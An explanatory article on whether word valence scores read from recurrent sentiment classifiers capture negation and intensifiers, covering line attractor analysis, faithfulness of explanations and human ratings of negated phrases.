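# Whether word valence scores from a recurrent network capture negation and intensifiers

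## Recurrent networks, sentiment classification and word valence

Sentiment analysis uses computers to identify the opinion or feeling a text expresses. Most often, as Mohammad explains in *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), this means deciding whether the text is positive, negative or neutral, which is called its valence. The idea that single words have a valence is older than the field. In a 1957 study, Osgood and colleagues asked people to rate words on scales between opposites such as heavy and light, strong and weak, and good and bad. The scale from good to bad accounted for more of a word's connotation than any other. Valence can be written as a signed number, which is positive for "awesome" and negative for "awful".

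A recurrent neural network processes a text one word at a time and stores information about the words so far in a vector called the hidden state. Researchers have trained many such networks to judge the sentiment of reviews. From a trained network, they can extract a word valence score for each word in its vocabulary, which measures how the word shifts the network's output regardless of the words around it. The full list of scores is called a word valence map, and it looks like an explanation of the network. "Awesome" scores near the top, "awful" near the bottom, and "the" around zero.

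The map has no entry for "not awesome" or "extremely awful". A reader has to estimate the network's response to those phrases from the entries for single words, most obviously by adding them up, but the network may not combine words that way. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, concluded that in nearly all cases their networks were mainly counting positive and negative words. They also suspected that their analysis had missed some mechanism for phrases like "not bad", because their best networks were a few percentage points more accurate than a model that ignores word order. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) looked for that mechanism in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*. Their probes included "awesome" and "awful", each alone,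 after "not" and after "extremely".

### The task and the reviews

In sentiment classification, a network labels a review as positive or negative. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights until its predictions mostly match the correct labels on many reviews. Each label covers a whole review, so it does not show which words are positive or what "not" does to the word after it. If the network learns anything about negation, it does so because negation helps to predict the labels.

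Three collections of reviews supply most of the evidence. The largest comes from Yelp, where customers review restaurants, bars and other businesses. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, used it to create a two-class task with 560,000 training reviews and 38,000 test reviews, half of them positive and half negative. The labels are based on the reviewers' star ratings. One and two stars count as negative. The paper lists the positive class as "3 and 4", which is probably an error, since *On the rate of convergence of a classifier based on a Transformer* (2021) gives four and five. The average Yelp review is about 175 words long, so a network can mishandle a "not" and still classify the review correctly.

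The second collection is Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, usually called IMDB after the film site. It has 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, all strongly positive or strongly negative. Lukewarm reviews, where a single qualifying word might decide the sentiment, are therefore scarce.

The third dataset, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, is small compared with Yelp, but unlike the other two it has human labels for phrases and separate labels for the words inside them. To build it, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, took 11,855 sentences from film reviews, used a parser to split each one into nested phrases, and paid online workers to rate all 215,154 phrases, with three judges for each. The workers saw the phrases in random order, so that the rest of the sentence would not influence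 their ratings, and moved a slider with 25 positions from very negative to very positive. Most ratings fell on five of those positions, so the published labels have five classes. For a positive-or-negative task, Socher and colleagues dropped the neutral sentences, which left 6,920 for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing.

### How a recurrent network reads a review

At each step the network combines two things, the hidden state left over from the previous word and the current word, into a new hidden state:

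$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ stands for the word at position $t$. In the networks of Maheswaranathan and Sussillo it is a vector with one slot for each of about 90,000 vocabulary words, all zeros except for a one in the slot of the current word. The function $F$ is the same at every step, and training sets its weights. After the last word the network computes its readout, also called the logit:

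$$w \cdot h + b$$

The readout is a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state plus a constant $b$. The prediction is positive if the readout is above zero and negative if it is below. A researcher can compute the readout after every word, instead of only at the end, to see how each word changes the prediction. With more than two classes, the network needs one readout per class. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis to that case in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*.

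The update formula poses a difficulty for word valence maps because $F$ takes the old state and the new word together. "Awesome" can therefore move the readout by one amount after "the" and by a quite different amount after "not". A change in a word's contribution due to the surrounding words or the word's place in the text is called a context effect. The formula doesn't guarantee context effects, since a network could in principle learn an $F$ under which each word adds the same fixed amount everywhere.

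Four versions of $F$ matter here. The oldest and simplest is the vanilla RNN, which multiplies the old state by one matrix and the new word by another, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve such as tanh, which flattens out at both ends. Because the curve bends, the same word adds less when the sum is already near a flat part. If the curve were a straight line, a word would add the same vector to the state at every position. Within a single step, the old state can change what the new word contributes only through this bend.

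The other three have gates. A gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes afresh at each step from the old state and the current word and then uses as multipliers. The simplest gated design is the update gate RNN, which Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) introduced in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*. It first computes a proposed new state $c_t$, exactly as a vanilla network would, and then mixes it with the old one:

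$$h_t = g_t \cdot h_{t-1} + (1 - g_t) \cdot c_t$$

Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 0.8 and its proposed value is −0.4. If the gate is 0.9, the entry becomes 0.72 − 0.04 = 0.68, which is close to the old value. If the gate is 0.1, it becomes 0.08 − 0.36 = −0.28. The gate depends on the old state, so the effect of "not" on that state can change how much the next word alters it.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) adds a second gate, which controls how much of the old state goes into the proposed new state. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps a memory vector separate from the hidden state. Its three gates control how much old memory to keep, how much new material to add, and how much of the memory to pass on to the hidden state.

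When a vanilla recurrent network, which has no gates, fails on a phrase like "not awesome", the cause may be its training rather than an inability to represent negation. Collins and colleagues tuned each architecture over hundreds to thousands of training runs per task and found that vanilla networks could store slightly more about a task per parameter than gated ones, but were far harder to train. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that training was also why their own vanilla network failed on such phrases.

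In the 2019 study, the four network designs mostly learned a similar solution, which was to keep a running total of sentiment along a line of nearly stable hidden states, called a line attractor. A running total is what one would expect if word scores alone determined the network's prediction.

### The bag-of-words model

The simplest source of word scores is a bag-of-words model, which has no recurrent network. It counts how often each word occurs in a text, multiplies each count by a learned weight for that word, and adds the results to a constant. Zhang and colleagues trained a version that counted the 50,000 most frequent words. They used logistic regression, a standard method that chooses the weights so that the sum, once converted to a value between 0 and 1, gives the probability of each label.

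Take the three words "was not awesome", with invented weights of 0 for "was", −0.8 for "not" and +2.0 for "awesome", and a constant of zero:

$$0 + (-0.8) + 2.0 = +1.2$$

The sum is above zero, so the model predicts a positive review, with a probability of about 0.77. Any other ordering of the words, such as "Awesome was not", gets the same score because the model uses only word counts.

The bag-of-words approach is crude but works rather well. Zhang and colleagues' bag-of-words model classified about 92% of Yelp test reviews correctly. Socher and colleagues point out that long texts are easier to classify because a few strong words, such as "awesome" or "exhilarating", are usually enough to determine the sentiment. Single sentences provide less evidence, and accuracy in classifying them as positive or negative had not exceeded 80% for several years before Socher and colleagues' treebank.

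The weights of a bag-of-words model are a word valence map that explains the model completely. Adding one more "awesome" to any text raises the score by exactly 2.0. The same map is much weaker evidence about how a recurrent network trained on the same reviews works. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used bag-of-words weights to choose which words to treat as positive, negative or neutral, but they got their evidence about the network by separately measuring what those words did inside it.

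People can also write the scores by hand. Taboada (2016), in *Sentiment Analysis*, describes a dictionary that scores words from −5 to +5, with "good" at +3, "excellent" at +5 and "terrible" at −5. Learned scores instead follow the training data. Mohammad's example is "unpredictable", which is praise for a film's plot but a complaint about a car's steering. Taboada points out that a dictionary-based system that counts only the evaluative words will count both "good" and "not good" as positive, and learned scores share this limitation.

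### Modifiers and their scope

A modifier is a word that changes what other words contribute. Mohammad notes that such words can alter the sentiment of a sentence while having little sentiment of their own, and gives "may" in "may be good" as an example. A negator moves sentiment towards the opposite pole ("not awesome"). An intensifier strengthens the sentiment of the word it modifies ("extremely awful"), and a downtoner weakens it ("slightly awful").

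Usage in the literature varies. Taboada, for instance, uses "intensifier" for words that either strengthen or weaken, and calls the strengthening ones amplifiers. Mohammad remarks that even linguists struggle to produce complete lists of these words. The narrow sense of "intensifier", which covers only strengthening words, is more convenient for studying how a network handles "extremely".

Early systems handled negators and intensifiers with simple arithmetic. Taboada describes a scheme in which a positive adjective worth 2 becomes 3 with an amplifier and 1 with a downtoner. She adds that the size of the shift also depends on the modifier, since "extraordinarily" and "rather" differ, and on the strength of the word being modified. For negators, the usual rules were to flip the sign of the score or to shift it by a fixed amount. Human ratings fit neither rule neatly. In *The Effect of Negators,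 Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) found large average shifts for negators and small, inconsistent ones for degree adverbs, which include most intensifiers and downtoners.

The scope of a modifier is the stretch of text that it affects. In "the food was not awesome, but the staff were lovely", the scope of "not" includes "awesome" but not "lovely". A common rule of thumb starts the scope at the word after the negator and ends it at the next punctuation mark. This rule works for the example above, but it fails on a sentence from the treebank about a film that "doesn't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor", because the negation continues past the comma.

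Socher and colleagues gave their model a parse tree, which shows which words belong together. The recurrent networks described above have no parse tree and process text from left to right. For "not" to affect a word four places later, the hidden state has to retain some information about "not" for four steps.

### Faithful to the model, or right about English

A word valence map is faithful if it matches what the network does. Whether the network is right about language is a separate question.

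If a network scores "was not awesome" exactly as the bag-of-words model did, by adding the three word scores to get +1.2, a map of those scores describes the network accurately, even though the network misclassifies the phrase. If a second network correctly classifies the phrase as negative, adding up the same scores no longer describes what the network does. A map of single words may therefore fit a network worse as the network gets better at handling negation.

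Socher and colleagues observe that calling a film "not terrible" ranks it above terrible films but doesn't praise it. If a network's readout jumps to strongly positive at "not terrible", the network has made a mistake, and a faithful account of the network has to include that jump. An account that showed a mild improvement instead would be false, even though it would look more sensible.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people, and they want it kept strictly separate from faithfulness. Their worst case is a judge who relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and on an explanation that is persuasive but wrong about the model. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should involve neither human opinions of the explanation nor the correct labels for the task. *Benchmarking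 Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that likewise separates an accurate description of a model's decision-making from a sound argument for the right answer. By this standard, evidence that a map of word valence is faithful has to come from the network's own outputs, not from whether "awesome" and "awful" land where an English speaker would put them.

Jacovi and Goldberg also note that explanations that colour each word of a text by its importance assume that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another. They report this assumption as common practice but decline to endorse it. A word valence map requires a stronger assumption, because it gives "awesome" the same score in every sentence, whereas a coloured text scores the word only within one sentence.

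Strict faithfulness is probably out of reach for any explanation much simpler than the model it describes. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which can vary between tasks and between kinds of input. An explanation could then describe how a network classifies 175-word Yelp reviews well but describe how the same network handles "not awesome" poorly.

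## How a valence score is read from a recurrent network

Unlike a bag-of-words model, a recurrent network has no list of word weights to read scores from, and a word's effect on the prediction can depend on the words before and after it. To get a single score for a word, a researcher has to choose where in the input to put the word and at what point in the input to take the reading.

Researchers read a word's valence score from a recurrent network in three main ways. They feed the network the word alone, average the word's effect over many real texts, or calculate how far the word moves the hidden state along the direction that represents the running total of valence. These methods can give quite different scores for the same word in the same network.

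### Feeding the network one word

The network starts in its initial state $h_0$, reads the one word $x$, and gives a readout:

$$w \cdot F(h_0, x) + b$$

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo compared "awesome" and "awful" in this way across their four network designs. The method needs little computation because it runs the network for one step per word and uses no reviews.

Each word's score is its readout minus the readout for an empty input, which may not be zero. If an empty input gives +0.2 and "awesome" gives +1.7, the score for "awesome" is +1.5. Without the subtraction, every score would be 0.2 too high. The ranking would stay the same, but a slightly negative word could look positive.

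Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained the initial state $h_0$ along with the network's other weights, whereas Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, started their LSTMs from a vector of zeros. A trained initial state can change how the network treats the first word, as it did in the network that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo examined.

### Averaging over many texts

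Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, scored each word by removing it from a text, measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, and averaging the changes over all test examples that contained the word. In an LSTM trained on the Stanford treebank, "masterpiece" and "dreadful" tied for the highest score, 32. The score therefore measures a word's importance to the prediction, not its valence. Giving the two words opposite signs would require measuring the change in the readout instead of the change in the correct label's log-likelihood.

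Murdoch and Szlam rewrote the output of an LSTM as a product with one factor per word. They then averaged a word's factor for the positive class over all its occurrences and divided by the same average for the negative class. A ratio above 1 means the word favours a positive prediction, and the logarithm of the ratio is a signed number that could serve as a valence score.

Averaging a word's scores hides how they differ between texts. In Li and colleagues' bidirectional LSTM, which reads each text both forwards and backwards, "best" has an average importance of 4.9. But in a review saying that "the best way to hope for" any enjoyment of a film was to lower one's expectations, "best" scored −0.80, meaning that the network did better without it. The average also depends on how often each kind of phrase appears in the collection. For example, "worth" appears in "not worth the money", which Murdoch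 and Szlam list among the top negative phrases for their Yelp network, and in "well worth your time", which they list among the top positive ones for their treebank network.

### Finding the running total

Before measuring how far a word moves the running total, a researcher has to find where the network stores that total in its hidden state. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did this in 2019, using an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews as their main example.

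The researchers ran 1,000 test reviews through the network and collected all the hidden states. They then applied principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which the states vary most. The top two or three directions carried about 90% of the variance, although the hidden state has hundreds of entries. Before training, the states had spread over many more directions. When the researchers plotted the trained network's path through a review, the state started near the centre and drifted towards one end for a positive review and the other for a negative one. Words like "amazing" and "great" pushed it towards the positive end, "bad" and "horrible" pushed it towards the negative end, and neutral words barely moved it.

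The pattern suggested a line attractor. A gutter gives a rough picture of one: a ball pushed up the side rolls back to the bottom, but a ball pushed lengthwise stays where it stops. For the network, the bottom of the gutter is a row of fixed points, which are hidden states that stay the same when no word comes in:

$$h^* = F(h^*, 0)$$

If sentiment words push the state along the row and nothing pushes it back, its position records the total so far.

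Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested this in steps. They first put the network into states picked at random from those it had visited on test reviews, and let it run without input. It came almost to rest within a few steps, so the network is usually close to a fixed point while it reads. To locate the fixed points, they searched for hidden states that minimise

$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2$$

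where $N$ is the number of entries in the hidden state. The quantity $q$ measures how far the state would move in one step without input. They started the search from many different states and kept the results with $q$ below $10^{-8}$, which gave them about 500 fixed points for each architecture. These are approximate, since the state still creeps a little. The points lay along a single curve, and the main direction of the curve lined up with the readout weights $w$. Moving along the curve therefore changes the prediction, and resting on it preserves the prediction.

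### The lasting effect of one word

The next step was to work out what a single word does near this line. Close to a fixed point, a smooth function such as $F$ is nearly linear, so the researchers replaced it with its first-order approximation:

$$h_t - h^* \approx J_{rec}\,(h_{t-1} - h^*) + J_{inp}\,x_t$$

The recurrent Jacobian $J_{rec}$ describes how a small change in the previous hidden state alters the new one. The input Jacobian $J_{inp}$ does the same for a small change in the current input.

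Suppose the network sits at $h^*$ when the text begins. After the first word, its displacement is $J_{inp}x_1$. The second step multiplies that displacement by $J_{rec}$ and adds the new word, which gives $J_{rec}J_{inp}x_1 + J_{inp}x_2$. Carrying on to the last word, at position $T$:

$$h_T - h^* \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} J_{rec}^{\,T-t}\, J_{inp}\, x_t$$

A word that the network reads $k$ steps before the end therefore contributes $J_{rec}^{\,k} J_{inp}\, x$ to the final state.

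How much of this contribution survives depends on what repeated multiplication by $J_{rec}$ does to it. The matrix has special directions, its eigenvectors, along which each multiplication simply scales a displacement by a fixed factor, the eigenvalue. In terms of these directions, or modes, the contribution of the word is

$$J_{rec}^{\,k} J_{inp}\, x = \sum_a \lambda_a^{k}\; r_a\, (\ell_a^\top J_{inp}\, x)$$

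The expression in brackets is a number that measures how strongly the word excites mode $a$. The factor $\lambda_a^k$ is the share of that excitation that remains after $k$ steps, and $r_a$ is the direction of the mode in the hidden state. A mode with an eigenvalue just below 1 decays slowly. Its time constant, $\tau = 1/|\ln|\lambda||$, is the number of words it takes for the excitation to shrink to about 37% of its original size.

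In the Yelp LSTM the slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words. The next two lasted about 100 words, and the rest were faster. At the end of a 175-word review, the slowest mode still holds about 84% of the push from the first word. A mode with a time constant of 100 holds 17%, and one with a time constant of 10 holds practically nothing. Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore kept only the slowest mode and treated its eigenvalue as exactly 1, so that the timing of the word drops out:

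$$\text{lasting effect} \approx r_1\,(\ell_1^\top J_{inp}\, x)$$

They named the number in brackets the input projection. It is a word valence score, a single signed number for each word that does not depend on the neighbouring words. Multiplying it by $w \cdot r_1$ converts it into units of the readout.

The researchers checked these scores on 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words. On average, positive and negative words had large input projections of opposite sign, and neutral words had projections near zero. This held at fixed points all along the line. The direction $r_1$ also pointed along the line, so a sentiment word moves the state from one fixed point towards the next. Networks of all four designs, trained on Yelp, IMDB and the Stanford treebank, gave broadly similar results, though the vanilla network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. A NeurIPS reviewer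 of the study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues pointed out that the gap between positive and negative words varied between networks.

The agreement along the line means that, at least for large groups of words, a positive word pushes in the positive direction whether the review so far has been positive or negative. The result doesn't cover the effect of the words immediately before the positive word.

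### What the linear picture leaves out

Each word's term in the sum above is independent of the other words, so the linearised network must treat "not bad" as "not" plus "bad", whatever the real network does. Because the method assumes that words act independently, the neat separation of positive and negative words is not evidence that they do. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected this gap when they wrote of an unknown mechanism for "not bad", and the same NeurIPS reviewer had asked them to show at least what that expression does to the hidden state. In 2020 Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that modifiers push the state off the line, and the input projection discards movement in those directions.

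Choosing the test words by their bag-of-words weights weakens the check further. Words with extreme weights have fairly constant effects across contexts, because a model that ignores context would not otherwise give them large weights. They are also only a few hundred words from a very large vocabulary. A modifier such as "extremely", which appears in both rave reviews and furious ones, could easily get a weight near zero and look neutral. The map does well on the words where one would expect it to, but the 2019 study did not test it on the hard ones.

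The linear approximation is also inexact. When the researchers ran the LSTM and its linear version one step forward from the same state, the results differed by about 10% of the length of the whole hidden state. A single word usually changes only part of the state, so the error may be larger relative to the change the word makes. These errors build up over many steps, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch came within about 3% of the LSTM, so the poor performance seems to come from the accumulated errors and not from linearity itself.

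Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, one of whom also worked on the 2019 study, address these problems in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021). They note that the usual search finds a collection of fixed points but gives no rule for which one to use at a given hidden state. Analysts generally use the nearest. The mathematical justification for linearising is also incomplete, because it rests on a theorem about fixed points where every mode clearly shrinks or grows, and a line attractor has a mode that does neither. Smith and colleagues add that this has not caused serious trouble in practice.

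Their remedy is to train the network together with a second system that approximates it in linear steps and learns which point to linearise around. On a synthetic memory task, the second system followed whole sequences with much less error than the standard method made in single steps. They tested it on two synthetic tasks and on recordings from a monkey's motor system, but not on sentiment. Joint training changes the network, pushing it towards solutions that linear steps can describe, so the method can't explain an already trained sentiment classifier.

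A single slow direction may also miss some of the sentiment the network stores. In *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, Naiman and Azencot (2021) fitted one matrix to predict each hidden state of a GRU trained on IMDB from the previous state. Classifications based on the predicted states agreed with the network's own on more than 99% of test reviews. The matrix had four eigenvalues with magnitude above 0.99, and Naiman and Azencot concluded that the network stores sentiment in several dimensions, with two modes tracking positive words and two tracking negative ones.

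The disagreement with the 2019 study may be partly about which modes count as slow. A time constant of 100 words corresponds to an eigenvalue of 0.99, so the second and third modes of the Yelp LSTM fall right at Naiman and Azencot's threshold, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues themselves allowed that there might be a few slow modes. Naiman and Azencot also padded their reviews to 1,000 steps, though fewer than 2% of IMDB reviews are even 800 words long, so much of the movement they fitted took place while the network was reading padding. Still, if several modes last as long as a review, the projection onto the slowest one misses part of a word's lasting effect. A safer score would add up the effects of all the slow modes on the readout.

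Naiman and Azencot also coloured the words of individual reviews by the size of the state's projection onto these modes. In one positive review, "amazing" stood out but "good" did not. The projection onto a different mode was large at phrases such as "not bad", "terribly wrong" and "quite ok". These are a few hand-picked examples, but they suggest that the state responds to single sentiment words and to modified phrases along at least partly separate directions.

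### The beginning and end of a review

Feeding the network a single word avoids the linear approximation, because the network itself computes the score. It also removes the context of other words, but not the context of position, since the only word in a review is both its beginning and its end. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that their best network, a GRU trained on Yelp, gives extra weight to words at the beginning and end of a review.

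Sentiment words have a larger effect at the start of a review because of the network's initial state, $h_0$. The researchers were surprised to find that training had put $h_0$ far from the line attractor. Both positive and negative words moved the readout more from $h_0$ than from a point on the line, as if the network had just processed the word "extremely". This emphasis fades as the state settles towards the line.

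To test whether this helps the network, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the part of $h_0$ that lies in the two main directions used by modifiers. Test accuracy fell by 0.17 percentage points (68 reviews) and training accuracy by 0.23 points. Removing two random directions from $h_0$ made no difference, so the loss is specific to the directions that carry the emphasis.

A different mechanism gives extra weight to words near the end of a review. When the network reads a sentiment word, the readout jumps, then falls back to a steady value over about 50 steps. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo traced most of this temporary effect to two modes with time constants of about 20 and 7 words. When they removed these modes, the jump shrank or disappeared for "awesome", "good", "bad" and "awful". The temporary effect of a word in the middle of a long review fades before the network makes its prediction,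 but a word within roughly the last 20 still has some of that effect.

The researchers tested this by adding 50 empty steps to the end of every review, so that the effects of all the words could settle. Test accuracy fell by 0.05 points, or 20 reviews, and training accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

Both drops in accuracy are tiny, but we can infer little from them about how distorted a word's score is. A 175-word review usually has plenty of evidence, so changing the weight of a few words flips the prediction only if the total was already close to zero. In a one-word review, no other words dilute the change.

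### What happens to the score of "awesome"

The worked example below shows how large the distortion could be. It uses rounded values of the two time constants that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured, but the sizes of the effects are invented.

Suppose "awesome" appears in the middle of a long review. It leaves a lasting contribution of 0.6 to the readout, plus two temporary contributions of 0.3 each. After $k$ more words its total contribution is

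$$0.6 + 0.3\,e^{-k/20} + 0.3\,e^{-k/7}$$

At the moment the network reads the word, $k$ is 0 and the contribution is 1.2. Ten words later it is about 0.85, and after fifty words it is 0.62, close to its steady value. Suppose also that the initial state strengthens the first word of a text by a quarter. The contribution of "awesome" to the final readout then depends on where it stands:

| Position of "awesome" | Contribution to the final readout |
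|---|---|
| Middle of a long review | 0.60 |
| First word of a long review | 0.75 |
| Last word of a long review | 1.20 |
| Alone | 1.50 |

With the baseline of 0.2 from earlier, the network's readout for "awesome" alone would be 1.7. Using this readout as the word's valence score would overstate its usual contribution almost threefold. Even after subtracting the baseline, the score would be two and a half times the usual contribution, although the example contains no modifier and no word that changes its meaning.

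Whether the error matters depends on how the map is used. If every word were inflated by the same factor, the ranking would not change, and "awesome" would still score above "good". But the sum of the scores would not reproduce the readout for a whole review, because most words in a review are neither first nor last. The inflation is also unlikely to be exactly uniform. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found the same kind of settling across a large set of positive and negative words, but the amount differed from word to word.

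The same problem affects tests of negation. The word "awesome" gets the full opening emphasis when it appears on its own, but some of that emphasis may have faded by the time it appears as the second word in "not awesome". The difference between the two readouts therefore combines the effect of "not" with the effect of word position. Researchers can reduce the position effect by starting the network from a point on the line attractor, or after a stretch of neutral text, and by running it for about 50 empty steps before taking the reading.

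The input projection avoids both distortions because it starts from a fixed point on the line and keeps only the slowest mode. It therefore estimates the steady value, 0.6 in the example, and underestimates the effect of "awesome" as the last word of a review. Averaging over real texts gives a score between the steady value and the last-word effect, depending on where reviewers tend to put the word. If reviews often end with "highly recommended", those words will score above their steady value.

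### When one number per word is too few

With only two classes, the network needs to store one quantity, the balance of positive and negative evidence. Aitken and colleagues studied networks with more classes. They measured a word's effect as the average change in the hidden state, $h_t - h_{t-1}$, when the network processed that word. This average has a direction as well as a size.

For unordered topics, the network tracks one fewer quantity than there are classes. A network that sorts news stories into three topics stores its evidence as a position on a triangle, with one corner for each topic. The word "football" pushes the state towards the sports corner. Two numbers are enough to give the position because adding the same amount of evidence to all three topics doesn't change the prediction. A given word's push was fairly similar wherever the state was on the triangle, so word order made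 little difference to the prediction. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) builds on these results to study networks that detect what a user wants.

In a network trained to predict one to five stars on Yelp, a task closer to ordinary sentiment analysis, Aitken and colleagues found two slow modes and a flat sheet of fixed points instead of a line. The two dimensions corresponded roughly to sentiment and intensity. "Okay" counted as evidence for three stars. A single valence score from bad to good could not express this, because a neutral word and a word that is evidence for a middling rating would both score zero. "Horrible" also had a different effect from several uses of "poor".

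Aitken and colleagues built a toy language to show how this can work. Each word has a sentiment score and an intensity score: (2, 1) for "awesome", (1, −½) for "good" and (0, −2) for "okay". The scores add up over the text. One "awesome" gives (2, 1), and the positive intensity makes it a five-star review. Two uses of "good" give (2, −1), which has the same sentiment but negative intensity, so the review gets four stars. Networks trained on this language closely resembled those trained on real ratings.

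A simpler toy language had only "good", "bad" and a neutral word, with ratings based on sentiment alone. With three or five classes, the push from each word varied so strongly with the current hidden state that even its average direction was a poor summary. This language matched the real rating data less well, and the result may not apply to real reviews. But it shows that a word's effect can depend on the running total even in a language without modifiers.

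## How negators and intensifiers change sentiment in human judgement

Modifiers change the sentiment of English phrases, and a network that handles them correctly must get both the direction and the size of the change right. After "not", a network's readout for "awesome" could drop slightly, drop to about zero, or fall as low as its readout for "awful". Any of these would show that the network responds to negation, but each would give "not awesome" a different meaning. Researchers have asked people to rate words with and without modifiers to find out how English speakers understand such phrases. These ratings can be used to test how well a network handles modifiers, but not how faithful a word valence map is.

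### Two rules for negation

The simplest rule for negation reverses the sign. If $s(w)$ is the valence of a word $w$, then

$$s(\text{not } w) = -s(w)$$

Polanyi and Zaenen (2006), in *Contextual Valence Shifters*, proposed reversing the sign of a word's score when it is negated, as an improvement on programs that only counted positive and negative words. They scored "clever" +2 and "not clever" −2. Other researchers had already discussed how "not" flips valence, and Polanyi and Zaenen offered their scheme only as a proof of concept, but later papers regularly cite them for the reversal rule.

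Reversal works badly for strong words, as Taboada, Brooke and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis*. On their scale from −5 to +5, "excellent" scores +5, so reversal puts "not excellent" at −5, level with "atrocious". To most English speakers it sounds far milder than that, and arguably milder than "not good". Taboada and colleagues therefore moved the score a fixed distance $b$ towards the opposite pole:

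$$s(\text{not } w) = s(w) - \text{sign}(s(w)) \cdot b$$

The sign term is +1 for a positive word and −1 for a negative one. With $b = 4$, "not terrific" scores 5 − 4 = +1 and "not terrible" scores −5 + 4 = −1. These scores are close together, which fits a reviewer's use of both phrases about the same performer.

The two rules rank negated words in opposite orders. Reversal makes the most positive words the most negative, so "not excellent" scores lower than "not good". A fixed shift keeps positive words in their original order, so "not excellent" (+1) scores higher than "not good" (−1). Under this rule, the most negative negated phrases come from weakly positive words, such as "not acceptable" at 1 − 4 = −3.

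Taboada and colleagues tested both rules in a dictionary-based program on 5,100 texts. The fixed shift classified 78.74% correctly and reversal 78.37%, a difference of about 19 texts, which is not statistically significant. Whole reviews contain too much other evidence to separate even such different rules, so a proper comparison needs ratings of the phrases themselves.

### Rating phrases by comparison

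Kiritchenko and Mohammad collected such ratings for *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*. Their lexicon, SCL-NMA, has 3,207 terms. Of these, 1,621 are positive and negative words from Osgood's study of word meaning, and 1,586 are phrases that combine those words with one or more of 64 modifiers.

People find it hard to use a numerical scale consistently over thousands of items, so Kiritchenko and Mohammad used a method called best-worst scaling. An annotator sees four terms and picks the most positive and the most negative. The researchers made 6,414 such questions and had ten people answer each one. A term appeared in about eight questions, so its score rests on roughly 80 answers:

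$$s(w) = \frac{(\text{picks as most positive}) - (\text{picks as most negative})}{\text{answers to questions containing } w}$$

If people picked a term as the most positive in 50 of 80 answers and as the most negative in 2, its score would be (50 − 2)/80 = 0.60. Scores can range from −1 to +1.

Individual annotators disagreed fairly often, with only 80% of answers matching the most common answer to the same question. The combined scores were much more stable. When the researchers split the ten answers to each question in half and scored the terms separately from each half, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98.

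Kiritchenko and Mohammad also estimated how far apart two scores must be before people notice a difference. For pairs of terms that appeared in the same question, they counted how often the answers placed the higher-scoring term above the other. They could be 99.9% confident that people agreed with the order of the scores more often than chance when the gap was at least 0.069, which they call the least perceptible difference. This standard is lenient because agreement only slightly above chance meets it, and more answers would probably have lowered the threshold further.

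A term scores zero on this scale when people picked it as most positive and most negative equally often. How often they picked it depends partly on the other terms in the list, so zero may not be exactly neutral. This matters for the reversal rule, which flips scores around the neutral point. But an off-centre zero would shift every reversed score by the same amount, so it could not explain why words with similar scores have very different scores after the same negator.

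### What negators do to a word

The table gives the average change in score when a modifier precedes a word. Kiritchenko and Mohammad counted words scoring 0.3 or higher as positive and words scoring −0.3 or lower as negative. For degree adverbs, which can raise or lower a score, the figures are the average size of the change, regardless of direction.

| Modifier group | Positive words | Negative words |
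|---|---|---|
| Negators | −0.926 (265 phrases) | +0.791 (71 phrases) |
| Modals, such as "could" | −0.317 (258 phrases) | +0.238 (72 phrases) |
| Degree adverbs | 0.201 (435 phrases) | 0.166 (163 phrases) |

Negators lowered the score of the positive word in 264 of 265 phrases and raised the score of the negative word in all 71 phrases that had one. The size of the change varied, and neither reversing the score nor shifting it by a fixed amount predicts it well. Scores of strong words change more than those of weak words, which a fixed shift doesn't allow, but much less than reversal requires.

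The rules can be very inaccurate, as three positive words with similar scores show. The last column below uses the average change of 0.926 as the fixed shift.

| Word | Alone | After "never" | Reversal | Fixed shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.556 | −0.542 | −0.556 | −0.370 |
| easy | 0.598 | −0.112 | −0.598 | −0.328 |
| better | 0.486 | +0.666 | −0.486 | −0.440 |

Reversing the word's score predicts the rating of "never good" almost exactly but misses "never better" by more than a full point, presumably because people read it as "it has never been better". No plausible adjustment of $b$ would help, because the three words' own scores are within about 0.11 of one another. Any smooth rule that uses only those scores will give the negated phrases similar values, but their ratings span 1.2 points.

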